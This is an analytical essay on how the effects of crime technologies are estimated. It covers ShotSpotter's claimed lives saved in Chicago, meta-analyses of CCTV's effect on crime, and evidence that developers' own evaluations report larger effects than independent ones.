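The Crime Lab gave "a 3-in-4 chance" that ShotSpotter saved about 85 lives. This wording is misleading, because 85 was the middle of the range of likely effects, so the chance that ShotSpotter saved at least 85 lives was about one in two. The 3-in-4 figure was presumably the chance that it saved any lives.

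The caution soon disappeared. The editorial said there was "no question" that Chicago needed ShotSpotter. In 2026 SoundThinking wrote that the Crime Lab had estimated that ShotSpotter "directly contributes to" saving approximately 85 people each year, and repeated the 3-in-4 chance only in an appendix.

In November 2026 a larger study, *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026), reduced the estimate to about 49 lives saved a year. Philip Cook and Adam Soliman, who had evaluated the Durham pilot, were among the researchers. They used records of more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago from 2010 to September 2024, according to Hecke's *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (2026). The difference at the borders was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that settling the question by the usual standard would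 take about 87 years of data.

They argue that a city should not treat this as proof that ShotSpotter saved nobody. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing a death at $13.6 million, so preventing 0.66 deaths a year would cover the cost. They estimate a 70% to 99.6% chance that the benefits exceeded the costs. The higher figure assumes that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings.

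These numbers probably rest on an assumption that the sensors cannot have made things worse. In a rough reconstruction, if the estimate of 49 lives has a standard error of about 92, there is a 70% chance that the true figure is above 0.66. Excluding every value below zero raises that chance to 99.6%, because almost all the remaining values are above 0.66.

The same standard error fits the 87 years. To be significant, an estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero, but 49 is only 0.53 standard errors away. Because precision grows with the square root of the amount of data, the study would need

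(1.96 / 0.53)² ≈ 14 times as much data,

and all 12 districts had had sensors for a little over six years.

If this reconstruction is right, the 99.6% is very weak evidence about ShotSpotter. An estimate of zero lives saved, with the same standard error, would have produced 99.4% under the same assumption. The 70% is more informative, but the accompanying range runs from about 130 more deaths a year to 230 fewer.

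Chau and colleagues are right that a city need not wait for statistical significance before it spends $9 million, since cities make many decisions on weaker evidence than this. But it should also consider what else the money could buy, and the alerts take up officers' time as well. Officers spent 75 hours a day on them, or about 27,000 hours a year. In their 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares also found that police dispatches to medical emergencies took nearly a minute longer after the sensors were installed. A comparison of shooting victims would not count anyone who died of another cause because help came late.

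The death rate among known victims could also fall without anyone being saved. If 17 of every 100 known victims die, and alerts then lead police to 16 people with minor wounds who would otherwise never have entered the records, there are still 17 deaths but now 116 victims. The death rate falls by 2.3 percentage points, to 14.7%. Saving 49 lives among 2,124 shootings would lower it by about the same amount. There is no evidence that alerts added victims to the records on this scale, but counting deaths per resident instead of per victim could help to rule it out.

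Evidence from smaller cities is mixed. In Durham, Cook and Soliman identified one victim whose life ShotSpotter quite plausibly saved. Officers arrived less than four minutes after the shooting and stopped the bleeding, although somebody had called 911 within 47 seconds of the first alert. One life in 52 shootings with victims is about 2%, similar to the Chicago estimate, but a rate based on a single case could easily be several times too high or too low. In Camden, New Jersey, a hospital study found that police arrived in 3.7 minutes with ShotSpotter and 5.4 without it. The study also found that death rates did not change, which Piza mentions in Vital City, but SoundThinking cites only the arrival times.

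Data from Durham also cast doubt on the company's claim about victims for whom nobody calls 911. SoundThinking says that fewer than 20% of gunfire incidents in Chicago lead to a 911 call, and that its alerts were the only reason officers and paramedics came to the rest. But most gunfire hits nobody, and in Durham residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 shootings in which somebody was wounded or killed, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26. According to WTTW News, Chicago also never used the alerts to dispatch paramedics.

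### From less crime to lives saved

The main argument for gunshot detection has changed over the years. According to the summary of Piza's research in Northeastern University's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter*, the original sales pitch promised more arrests and convictions, and therefore less gun violence. Chicago's police once credited ShotSpotter with a fall in shootings. Asked about that claim by a University of Virginia writer, the economist Jennifer Doleac said there was very good evidence that the technology detected gunfire, but questioned whether it affected "anything that we care about", such as lives saved or cases solved.

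By 2026 SoundThinking described the system's core purpose as detecting unreported gunfire and getting help there faster. Vargas accused the company of changing its standard for success, since it had sold the technology to Chicago as a way to reduce crime. The city has changed its goals too. In its search for a replacement, it is asking for better detection, faster responses, more forensic evidence and quicker first aid, but not for fewer shootings.

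There is nothing wrong with changing a claim when new evidence suggests a different benefit. The Crime Lab's estimate was a good reason to look at survival, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. The mistake is to use evidence for one benefit as if it established another. SoundThinking's appendix says that combining its response-time studies with the research on unreported gunfire and the 85 lives produces "a public safety argument with a body count attached". But most of the studies it combines did not measure deaths:

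| Study | Response to gunfire | Cases solved | Shootings or violent crime | Deaths among victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piza and colleagues, Kansas City and Chicago | Mostly faster | No rise | No fall | Not tested |
| Cook and Soliman, Durham | Faster | No rise in arrests after 911 calls | Too few to tell | One life plausibly saved |
| Mares and Buettner, Winston-Salem | Faster dispatch | Not cited | 24% fall | Not cited |
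| Davis and colleagues, Detroit | No significant change in travel time | No change | 6.5% fall, weak evidence | Not tested |
| Chau and colleagues, Chicago | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | About 49 fewer a year, not significant |

("Not cited" means that the published summaries discussed here give no result.)

The company itself quotes a Pittsburgh city audit that found faster responses but no significant reduction in crime. Buchanan cites a 2026 research review that also found no consistent reduction in crime.

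Chicago may soon have a chance to produce better evidence. According to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*, voters approved the return in a November 2026 referendum, and the mayor was preparing to test a possible replacement. If the city installs a new system in stages, it could choose the order of the districts at random. It would still take decades to learn whether the sensors affect deaths, but police answer so many urgent calls that the comparison could soon show whether the sensors speed up responses to gunfire and slow down responses to everything else. The city would also need to own the data. Vargas told the council that SoundThinking owned the sensor data under the old contract, which left outsiders unable to check the company's claims.

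## Pooled reviews of CCTV and crime

Researchers have only a handful of studies of gunshot sensors, but they have evaluated CCTV often enough to combine dozens of area comparisons into one average, a method called meta-analysis. The average is a modest fall in crime, far smaller than some of the figures police announced when the first systems went live.

### Early claims in Airdrie and Glasgow

Airdrie, a small town near Glasgow, switched on 12 town-centre cameras in November 1992. Greengrass (1994), in *Long lens of the law*, reported the police's claim that crime had since fallen by 74% and that the number of solved crimes had almost trebled. The newspaper article does not specify which offences or dates these figures cover.

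Ditton and Short, in *Yes, It Works, No, It Doesn't*, independently evaluated the cameras using police records from the two years before and the two years after they were switched on. Crime was already falling before the cameras arrived, so they adjusted for underlying trends as well as for the seasons. On that basis, recorded crimes and offences fell by 21%, and the share that police solved rose from 50% to 58%. Crimes of dishonesty fell by 52%, more than any other large category, so it is hard to see where the 74% came from. By 1998, *Even criminals welcome street spy cameras* (Kossoff, 1998) attributed a figure of 21% to Airdrie's police.

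Glasgow installed 32 cameras in 1994. The local development agency expected them to bring the city £43 million of investment, 1,500 jobs and 225,000 extra visitors a year. Knox reported in *Bill Knox reports on the plan that will cover Glasgow's crime* that the region's chief constable pointed to pilot schemes elsewhere that had made "a significant impact". Ditton and Short evaluated the first year with the same method as in Airdrie and found that recorded crime had risen by 9% and the share of crimes solved had fallen from 64% to 60%.

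In Glasgow, violent crime fell by 22% while crimes of dishonesty rose by 23%. This was not called a failure, because cameras are supposed to reveal crimes that police would otherwise miss as well as deter crime. That is reasonable, but nobody can check a deployer's claim of success if either a rise or a fall would count. The people running a scheme need to say beforehand which crimes should fall.

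By then, Greengrass reported, the number of councils planning cameras had grown within a year from barely a handful to more than 300. Perth, which had little crime, wanted them partly because nearby Stirling and Dundee were installing systems that might push criminals its way. From 1998 the Home Office offered £170 million for 684 projects. In *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, an evaluation for the Home Office, Gill and Spriggs (2005) found that claims of success elsewhere had encouraged towns to bid without considering alternatives. They also found that some bidders had distorted their crime statistics to support a bid.

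Many of the published successes were before-and-after counts. At a station car park in Lewisham, vehicle crimes fell by 75% in four months, from 24 to 6. On five buses in North Shields, vandalism fell by 53%, from 51 incidents to 24. Neither evaluation had a comparison area.

### How a meta-analysis works

Both examples come from the list of rejected studies in Welsh and Farrington's 2008 review, *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime*. The review accepted an evaluation only if cameras were the main measure, crime figures were available from before and after installation for both the camera area and a reasonably comparable area without cameras, and each area had at least 20 crimes beforehand. Welsh and Farrington traced 94 evaluations and obtained 92. Of these, 44 met the criteria, and 41 of those had the numbers needed for pooling. Most of the 48 rejected evaluations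 had no comparison area.

The next step is to calculate each scheme's effect in the same way. Suppose these are the crime counts for one scheme:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With cameras | 200 | 150 |
| Without cameras | 200 | 180 |

A deployer who looks only at the top row can claim a 25% fall. The reviewers use all four numbers:

relative effect size = (200 × 180) / (150 × 200) = 1.20

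A value of 1 means no effect, and a higher value means crime fell in the camera area relative to the comparison area. A value of 1.20 corresponds to a relative fall of 17% (1 − 1/1.20).

For Airdrie, this calculation gives a fall of 44%. Recorded crime fell from 3,007 to 1,687 within view of the cameras and barely changed in the rest of the same police beats. The figure is about twice Ditton and Short's 21%, mainly because they adjusted for earlier trends and counted minor offences, which had risen. Neither figure is wrong, but a headline that gives only one of them doesn't show how much the result depends on these choices.

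Reviewers also need to know how much each result could owe to chance. If crimes happen independently, the variance of the effect size's logarithm is the sum of one over each count:

1/200 + 1/150 + 1/200 + 1/180 = 0.022

For the example, that gives a 95% range from 38% less crime to 12% more. Real crime counts vary more than this calculation assumes, since one thief may break into ten cars, so Welsh and Farrington enlarged the variance. Their adjustment widens the range to between 41% less and 17% more. A single scheme of this size therefore cannot show whether cameras work.

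The final step is to average the schemes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A common weight is one divided by the variance, which gives the example scheme a weight of 45. Suppose a much larger scheme had 2,000 crimes in each of the four cells, and so showed no effect. Its weight would be 500, and the pooled result would be a fall of 1.5%. An unweighted average of the two logarithms would give a fall of 9%.

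Using those weights makes sense if cameras have the same effect everywhere. If the effect differs between places, one large scheme should not dominate, so reviewers use a random-effects model, which adds the variance between schemes to each scheme's own variance. If that extra variance were 0.05, the two weights would be 14 and 19, and the pooled fall would be 7% instead of 1.5%.

Pooling reduces the role of chance, but it does not remove an error the studies share. If many towns installed cameras after a year of unusually high crime, regression to the mean would inflate the pooled average too.

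### A 16% average

Welsh and Farrington (2002), in *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television*, a first review for the Home Office, had covered 22 evaluations, of which half showed a desirable effect. In city centres and public housing, crime fell only about 2% more with cameras than without. By 2008 they had twice as many studies:

| Setting or crime | Studies | Relative effect size | Change in crime | 95% range |
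|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and town centres | 20 | 1.08 | −7% | −17% to +3% |
| Public housing | 8 | 1.07 | −7% | −28% to +20% |
| Public transport | 4 | 1.30 | −23% | −48% to +15% |
| Car parks | 6 | 2.03 | −51% | −66% to −28% |
| Vehicle crime, all settings | 22 | 1.35 | −26% | −40% to −9% |
| Violent crime, all settings | 23 | 1.03 | −3% | −9% to +4% |
| All schemes | 41 | 1.19 | −16% | −24% to −7% |

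The overall fall in crime is statistically significant, but car parks are the only setting with a significant result of their own. Results also varied so much between schemes that the average is a poor forecast for a new one. Fifteen schemes had significantly less crime than their comparison areas, three had significantly more, and 23 showed no significant difference. A rough calculation from the published range suggests that the underlying effects run from a fall of about half to a rise of about half. Some of that spread must come from badly matched comparison areas, because cameras are unlikely to increase crime that much.

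Some apparent increases in crime may also come from police recording more of it. One study compared five British towns that had installed cameras with five that had not. Police-recorded violence rose by 16% in the camera towns and 6% in the others. But hospital emergency departments treated 3% fewer assault victims in the camera towns and 11% more in the others. Relative to the comparison towns, police-recorded violence rose by 9% and the number of assault victims treated fell by 13%. The researchers argued that cameras had helped police discover more fights and stop them sooner.

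Welsh and Farrington's average uses the police figures, so it may understate how much cameras reduce violence. But in Cambridge, where Farrington helped evaluate the cameras, police-recorded crime fell by 14% in the area with cameras and 27% in the area without them. In surveys, the share of people who had been insulted, threatened, assaulted or mugged rose by two or three percentage points in both areas. The cameras may have led police to record more of the crime in the area they covered without making anyone safer.

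### The Home Office's own evaluation

The Home Office had paid for hundreds of CCTV schemes, so it had an interest in a good result when it commissioned Gill and Spriggs to evaluate 13 projects. Officials chose the projects partly because they expected good data from them, and the evaluators warned that the projects were not typical. One project covered two towns, so the evaluation included 14 systems, and police crime figures were available for 13 of them.

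Recorded crime fell in six of the 13 areas and rose in seven. Only two schemes did significantly better than their comparison areas. In one, a residential district called City Outskirts in the report, crime fell by 28%. But the cameras were installed after a sharp peak in recorded crime, which had coincided with new counting rules, and street lighting improved at about the time crime fell. The evaluators concluded that CCTV had definitely reduced crime in only one system, Hawkeye, which covered a network of station car parks.

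They left out Hawkeye as a special case and pooled the other 12 systems in two ways. A plain average gave an effect size of 1.02 (±0.14), or practically no effect. Weighting by precision gave 0.88 (±0.06), which would mean significantly more crime with cameras. That result depended largely on one borough with movable cameras, where crime had also risen in the surrounding area. Without that borough, the weighted figure was 0.96 (±0.08). Quoting the 0.88 as proof that cameras cause crime would have been as misleading as many of the early claims in favour of cameras.

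The surveys also undercut the claim that cameras would bring people back to places they avoided. In Glasgow, nearly a third of people polled had said they would visit the city centre more often at night. In Gill and Spriggs's areas, an average of 15% expected to start visiting places they had avoided, but after installation only 2% to 7% said they had. People who knew about the cameras worried more about crime than people who didn't, though they may already have been more anxious.

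Gill told the BBC that for the most part CCTV "did not produce a reduction in crime", according to Statewatch's *UK: Home Office reports show CCTV fails to cut crime*. A Home Office spokeswoman replied that the police still considered it essential. Wiseberg objected in the trade press that the study had left out thousands of successful private schemes and that the failures were due to poor planning and management, not the technology.

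The evaluation supports part of that defence, because it found projects without clear objectives, badly placed cameras and managers with no experience of CCTV. But a council's system includes whatever management the council can provide. Nor had anyone evaluated those thousands of private schemes well enough to call them successful.

To its credit, the Home Office published all of this, unlike some of the results from its burglary projects. Groombridge, a lecturer who had once worked there, agreed that it had not hidden the research, but complained that government and media publicity remained entirely positive.

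### The 40-year review

Piza and colleagues extended the earlier reviews to studies published up to 2017. They found 80 evaluations, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, and pooled 76. The average fall in crime was 13%, as reported in SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), and was statistically significant. If the newer studies had roughly the same weight as the older ones, they must have shown an average fall of about 9% to bring the figure down from 16%.

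Car parks again had the largest and most consistent reductions. The review also found a significant reduction in residential areas, where Gill and Spriggs's results had been mixed. It found no significant effect in the United States. Piza and colleagues recommend aiming cameras at vehicle and property crime and combining them with other measures.

Actively monitored cameras, which somebody watches live, were associated with less crime, while passive ones that only record were not. Operators may make the difference by sending help while a crime is happening, but they were not assigned to schemes at random, and well-staffed schemes may also have had better equipment or closer links with the police. The passive schemes in the 2008 review included three in Cincinnati that had no effect, so comparing active with passive systems partly means comparing Britain with America. Hawkeye, which had the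 best result in that review, counted as actively monitored, but its effect is hard to attribute to operators sending help. Each operator had at least 123 cameras, and Gill and Spriggs thought that much of the effect came from deterring thieves who saw the cameras.

A later analysis found the largest crime reductions where security staff ran the cameras, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Systematic Reviews of Video Surveillance in Public Places*. The analysis covers the same number of studies, 76, and has the same four authors as the 40-year review, so it is not independent confirmation.

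### From car parks to town centres

The car park results are the strongest evidence for cameras, and Hawkeye is the strongest of these cases. Vehicle crime in its car parks fell by 73% in a year, from 794 offences to 214, compared with a 10% fall at stations across England. The number of offences dropped steadily as cameras went live in more car parks. Fence repairs and other security work mostly came after crime was already low, so they cannot explain much of the fall.

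Gill and Spriggs also divided the car parks by how much crime they had before the cameras. Crime fell by 80% in the high-risk group, 62% in the medium-risk group and 37% in the low-risk group. Regression to the mean would have produced part of this pattern even without cameras, so these figures don't by themselves show that cameras work best where crime is worst.

Cameras that halve crime in a council's car parks don't have a similar effect in its high street, for several reasons. Car parks have few entrances, and in the studies that measured coverage, the cameras covered nearly all of the ground. All six car park schemes in the 2008 review also included other measures, such as better lighting or guards. Finally, car thieves have time to notice a camera and go elsewhere, while drunk people fighting outside a pub probably aren't thinking about being filmed.

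The mix of crimes also matters. Five of the six car park studies measured only vehicle crime, which is a small part of town-centre crime. In central Cambridge, vehicle crimes made up 224 of the 2,600 offences recorded before the cameras were installed. Even if the cameras had cut those crimes by 51%, as in the average car park scheme, total crime would have fallen by only about 4%.

Vehicle crime in central Cambridge fell by 53% after the cameras were installed, but it also fell by 54% in the comparison area, which had no street cameras. From the first figure alone, the council could have announced that cameras work as well in town centres as in car parks.

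Even the car park result may not hold everywhere. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) reviewed seven studies that used random assignment or natural experiments, in which some outside event decides who gets cameras. It reported that crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, with no benefit in parking facilities or suburban stations. This is nearly the reverse of what the larger reviews found. The seven studies are spread over streets, stations, parking, shops and football stadiums, so each finding rests on too few places to overturn the car park evidence. Still, the ranking of settings is less certain than the larger reviews suggest, and cameras in some streets may do better than the average town-centre scheme.

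### Displacement

Critics of the early schemes said that cameras only move crime to nearby places, which researchers call displacement. Offenders can also change the time, method, target or type of crime. But cameras can also reduce crime in nearby areas they don't cover, perhaps because offenders don't know exactly where the cameras point. Researchers call this a diffusion of benefits.

Displacement and diffusion can both distort the effect size if the comparison area is next door. If cameras prevent nothing but push 20 crimes across the street, crime might fall from 200 to 180 on one side and rise from 200 to 220 on the other. The relative effect size would be 1.22, an apparent fall of 18%, although the total is still 400. Diffusion would instead hide a real benefit. A sound study therefore needs three areas: one with cameras, one beside it to look for displacement, and one further away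 for comparison. Welsh and Farrington found that few studies had all three, and in 2008 they considered any conclusion premature.

The 40-year review found displacement in 6 of the 50 studies that looked for it and diffusion in 15, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. *Burnley CCTV Evaluation*, by Armitage, Smyth and Pease, reported less crime in the camera area, no movement of crime to neighbouring areas and some diffusion of benefits. Smyth worked for the borough council. In Airdrie, Ditton and Short estimated that the cameras had prevented 772 crimes. They found no sign that these crimes had moved to the surrounding areas, but warned that offenders may have travelled further.

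This is fairly good evidence that cameras don't usually displace all the crime they prevent, but weaker evidence that they displace none, because a small amount of displacement is hard to detect. On one estate in Gill and Spriggs's evaluation, burglaries fell by 13 after the cameras were installed and rose by 13 in the ring of streets around it. The evaluators attributed the increase to the cameras, but the ring had well over 100 burglaries a year, so a change of 13 could easily be chance.

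Crime can also move a very short distance. On another estate, vehicle crime fell by 23 offences within 100 metres of a camera and rose by 15 elsewhere on the estate. A study that looked for displacement only outside the estate would have missed this.

### Missing studies and low ratings

If councils publish evaluations only of successful schemes, a review will overstate the average effect. Welsh and Farrington tried to limit this publication bias by searching for unpublished work, and one of their most favourable town-centre results comes from an undergraduate dissertation. They still could not include evaluations that were never written.

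The Home Office evaluation allows a rough check for publication bias, because it reported on every scheme for which it had crime figures, whatever the results. Four of the 15 British town-centre schemes in the 2008 meta-analysis came from that evaluation. With each scheme counted equally, those four have an average effect size of 1.02, a 2% fall in crime. The other 11 average 1.20, a 17% fall. One would expect such a gap if disappointing evaluations were less likely to be published.

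With so few schemes, the gap could be due to chance. It could also be because most of the Home Office's town-centre projects added cameras to existing systems, so they may have had less to gain. The car park studies show no sign of publication bias either, though six studies are too few to rule it out. Publication bias usually leaves small studies with the best results, because small studies with poor results are the easiest to leave unpublished, but here the smallest study had the worst result and the most precise one, Hawkeye, had the best.

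A shortage of randomised trials also weakens the reviews. In 2008 there were no such trials of cameras in public areas. Piza and colleagues could cite several by 2019, including one that used cameras as part of a police patrol programme, but most of their 76 studies still compared areas chosen for cameras with other areas that had not been chosen.

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which grades systematic reviews, gives the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues a "Low" confidence rating. It is unclear what this implies about cameras, because 3ie has given different ratings to the same evidence. It rates the 2008 review by Welsh and Farrington "High", but rates their 2009 journal article, *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention*, "Low", even though the article has the same 44 studies and the same 16% and 51% reductions. 3ie also gives a "Low" to *Private security and Closed-Circuit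 Television (CCTV) surveillance*, the 2019 follow-up on security staff by Welsh, Piza and colleagues.

The listings don't explain the ratings, but both reviews use the same evidence, so the difference probably lies in how fully each publication documents its methods. The 2008 review runs to 73 pages and lists every rejected study with the reason, which a journal article rarely has room for. The McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention* rates the 2019 review higher than 3ie does, at four stars out of five. 3ie's low rating is a reason to treat the 13% as less firmly established than the number of studies suggests, but not to think the true effect is zero.

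### Cameras with AI analytics

None of these averages applies directly to cameras with AI analytics, meaning software that recognises faces or number plates, or alerts an operator to unusual behaviour. The studies in the 40-year review end in 2017, and nearly all the schemes in the earlier reviews depended on people watching screens or searching recordings. A vendor who cites the 13% to support an AI camera is using a result from a different product, much as Glasgow's chief constable used results from other towns.

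Software could plausibly help. In Glasgow's control room, Ditton and Short found two operators for 32 cameras and saw times when nobody was watching any of them. Software can monitor footage continuously, which could make cameras more effective if live monitoring is what makes them work. But it could also give operators too many false alarms to handle, because so little of the footage shows crime.

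A city that already has cameras could test the software's effect on crime more easily than the effect of the cameras themselves. It could switch the software on at a random half of its camera sites each month and compare crime there with crime at the other sites, using both hospital and police records for violence. The city would still need many sites and would have to check whether crime had moved to the streets between them.

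## Research on how results vary with who evaluates

Researchers in criminology, education and medicine have collected large numbers of evaluations and compared the average result by who carried them out. Most of the programmes in these studies are courses, therapies or teaching materials, not machines. Such comparisons are needed because a single dispute cannot show whether deployers' own evaluations generally come out too high. PredPol's founders, for example, may have reported a better result than outsiders would have, but nobody repeated their trial with different evaluators.

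### The size of the developer effect

To combine a trial that counts arrests with one that measures test scores, researchers put both on a common scale:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and pupils on a programme score three points higher than the others, the effect size is 0.2. That puts the average pupil on the programme ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

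Studies by a programme's developers tend to report larger effect sizes than independent studies, a pattern known as the developer effect. A 2005 study searched 50 earlier meta-analyses and found 12 that had tested whether the evaluator's role mattered. Eleven of the 12 reported larger effects when evaluators had influence over the programme. If the role made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The true probability is higher because meta-analyses in the same field often include the same trials.

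The 2005 study also pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending. Developers reported large effects on reoffending, while independent evaluators reported essentially none. Since all 300 trials were randomised, the gap cannot be due to developers choosing non-randomised designs, but developers might have been testing better programmes.

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared developers' and independent studies of the same programme, using the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Education Department archive of studies that meet set standards. Within the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies, after adjustment for other features of the studies. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which covers a 2019 draft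 of the paper, lists 96 independent studies and 73 by developers, with both kinds available for 18 programmes.

A gap of that size can change which programme a school buys. Suppose one programme has an effect size of 0.17 in a developer's study, and another has 0.13 in an independent study. The school would pick the first, but dividing its effect size by 1.7 to adjust for the gap leaves only 0.10.

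Wolf's team counted a study as the developer's even if the developer had paid an outside researcher to do it. The developer group therefore includes the equivalent of commissioned audits, so readers cannot infer from the 1.7 figure whether hiring outsiders makes the results more reliable.

Other fields show similar patterns of varying strength. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a systematic review, found significantly smaller effects when the evaluators had no part in designing or running the programme. In the 2025 update, *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review*, independent evaluators again reported the smallest average effect, 0.055, not distinguishable from zero. Psychotherapy researchers tend to get better results for the treatments they favour. According to *Effects of emotionally oriented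 parental interventions*, one large study found that this tendency was strongest when the treatment's developer was an author and also trained or supervised the therapists.

In medicine, the University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that industry-sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that favour the manufacturer. But according to the research blog Absolutely Maybe, there is still too much uncertainty about how far conflicts of interest bias clinical research.

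Some comparisons are also too small or too confounded to be conclusive. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites a review of family programmes in which effects were larger, but not significantly so, when evaluators probably had a conflict of interest. *Functional Family Therapy for families of youth (age 11–18) with behaviour problems* could not fully separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the country, because the therapy's developers had done no studies outside the United States.

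### Bias or better delivery

Two explanations dominate the debate. The cynical view is that developers' stake in money, reputation or conviction biases their choices in favour of success. The high-fidelity view is that developers get better results because they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody could yet reject the cynical view, which is a weaker claim than saying that bias causes the gap.

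Evaluators can skew results without committing fraud. *The researcher as a source of bias* discusses teachers who nudged pupils' results in a phonics check. It suggests that most were probably sincerely doing their best and didn't think a slight tweak would matter, and that some were probably reluctant to label young children as failing. An evaluator who must decide whether an ambiguous case counts as a success is in a similar position.

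The two views predict different results when one team delivers a programme and another evaluates it:

| Who delivers | Who evaluates | Effect if bias causes the gap | Effect if delivery causes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Larger | Larger |
| Developer | Independent team | Smaller | Larger |
| Others | Developer | Larger | Smaller |
| Others | Independent team | Smaller | Smaller |

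A replication in which outsiders both deliver and evaluate the programme cannot separate the two explanations, because each predicts a smaller effect. A more informative replication would let the developer train and supervise the staff but give the developer no access to the data.

Delivery could matter enough to explain the whole gap. A 2008 review of more than 500 studies of prevention programmes concluded that good delivery makes effects two to three times larger. Project ALERT, an American school course against drug use, shows how this might happen. In the original trials, teachers taught the course and fewer pupils took up cigarettes and marijuana. In an independent replication, adults and teenagers hired from outside the schools taught it, and it had no effect on drug use. The independent team later found that the course did affect cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose adult leaders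 were more conscientious, sociable and confident. That supports the high-fidelity view, although the team examined these subgroups only after finding no overall effect.

Other evidence counts against poor implementation as the explanation for disappointing results. Eisner and Nagin compared parents who had completed all four units of a parenting programme with similar parents who had not taken it. Unlike the programme's developers and distributors, they found no consistent effect on parenting or on children's behaviour. If poor take-up had caused the disappointing results elsewhere, these parents should have benefited, although they may have had weaker teaching than the parents in the developers' trials. Independent evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behaviour, and did so more where staff followed the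 programme more closely.

Both explanations also leave out where the trials take place. A company working with American energy utilities ran 111 randomised trials of a household energy-saving scheme, covering more than eight million people. The early trials tended to be at sites where the scheme was likely to work well, and the effect declined at later sites. Even if each trial were honest and well run, the first few would lead later customers to expect too large an effect. Comparison groups can also improve as ordinary services adopt what earlier trials found, so a later independent trial may show a smaller benefit even if the programme works as well as before.

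### Documented routes to a larger effect

The choice of measure is the best-documented way that evaluators affect results. According to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), Cheung and Slavin compared 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests, and about twice as large in small studies as in large ones.

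A vocabulary programme might teach 20 words and then test pupils on the same 20. Pupils in the comparison group never studied those words, so the programme will almost certainly appear to work, whether or not it improves anyone's reading. A review of 373 education studies, described by EdCentral, compared tests made by people with a stake in the programme with tests made by others. Tests made by people with a stake showed larger effects, and neither better delivery nor differences in study quality explained the gap. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

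Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed pupils' answers to each question in 32 randomised trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researchers' own tests than on independently developed ones. One possible reason is that a few questions closely match the lessons and show very large gains. But allowing for how unevenly the effect was spread across questions reduced the gap only to 0.12, so most of the gap remains unexplained. A single question can still matter a great deal, and Gilbert and Soland cite a trial in which dropping one cut the effect by 40%.

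But part of the gap may be real benefit that the independent tests miss. A broad reading test may include none of the words that a good vocabulary course taught. The developer's test measures whether pupils learned the material, but schools are usually paying for better reading, which the independent test measures.

Developers can also change whose results are counted. According to The Hechinger Report, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan told a conference about a study that dropped struggling pupils from the treated group if they didn't finish the programme, but kept struggling pupils in the comparison group. Suppose each group has 80 pupils who average 60 points and 20 who average 40, and the programme has no effect. Both groups average 56. If the 20 weaker pupils are dropped from the treated group, its average rises to 60. With a standard deviation of about 13 points, that 4-point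 difference gives an effect size of about 0.3.

Refusals can have the same result even if no one removes any pupils. The original, favourable study of Reconnecting Youth did not use random assignment, and far more young people refused to join the programme group than the comparison group. Those who agreed to join were probably more willing to change. The difference between this study's results and those of the later independent trials may therefore be due more to the design than to who did the evaluating.

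Disappointing results may also stay unpublished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold them. Public bodies that commission an evaluation usually expect a report whatever the result. *A framework for learning from null results* also distinguishes commissioned studies from those that developers choose to publish.

This kind of selection could produce most of the developer effect by itself. Suppose a programme has a true effect size of 0.10 and its developer runs many trials with about 180 pupils each. Chance will push about a quarter of the results below zero. If the developer calls those trials pilots and publishes only the rest, the average published effect will be 0.16, or 1.6 times the true effect, even if every report is accurate.

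A research team's own data may not support its announced results. In January 2007 a Swiss team announced that children in its trial had become less aggressive and hyperactive and smoked less. The trial had randomly assigned 84 school classes to a self-help course for parents, a life-skills course for pupils, both or neither. In *What Evidence for Prevention?*, Eisner (2007) recalculated the results from the team's own reports, including measures omitted from the published German report. The average of 27 comparisons was −0.04, slightly in favour of the children who got neither course. Two comparisons were statistically significant, one in each direction, about what chance would produce. The reports contained no smoking figures from before the courses, so nobody could tell whether smoking had fallen.

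The only significant benefit in the Swiss trial was in parents' ratings of their children's problems after the parents took the self-help course (effect size 0.38). Teachers rating the same kinds of problem saw no difference (−0.01), so a press release that quoted only the parents' result would have been accurate but badly misleading. The children may have behaved better only at home, but the parents also knew they had taken a course and may have wanted to see an improvement.

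Studies with weaker designs also tend to report more success, whoever conducts them. Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino (2001) found that criminal justice studies with weaker designs were more likely to report that a programme worked, and Cheung and Slavin found larger effects in education studies without random assignment. This fits Rossi's stainless steel law, but in the review of Functional Family Therapy, the ten randomised studies had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.06 for the other five. The updated review of school exclusion also found its largest average effect in randomised trials. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these reviews don't overturn the general pattern, but they show that random assignment doesn't guarantee a lower estimate.

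### Police evaluations and bias against a programme

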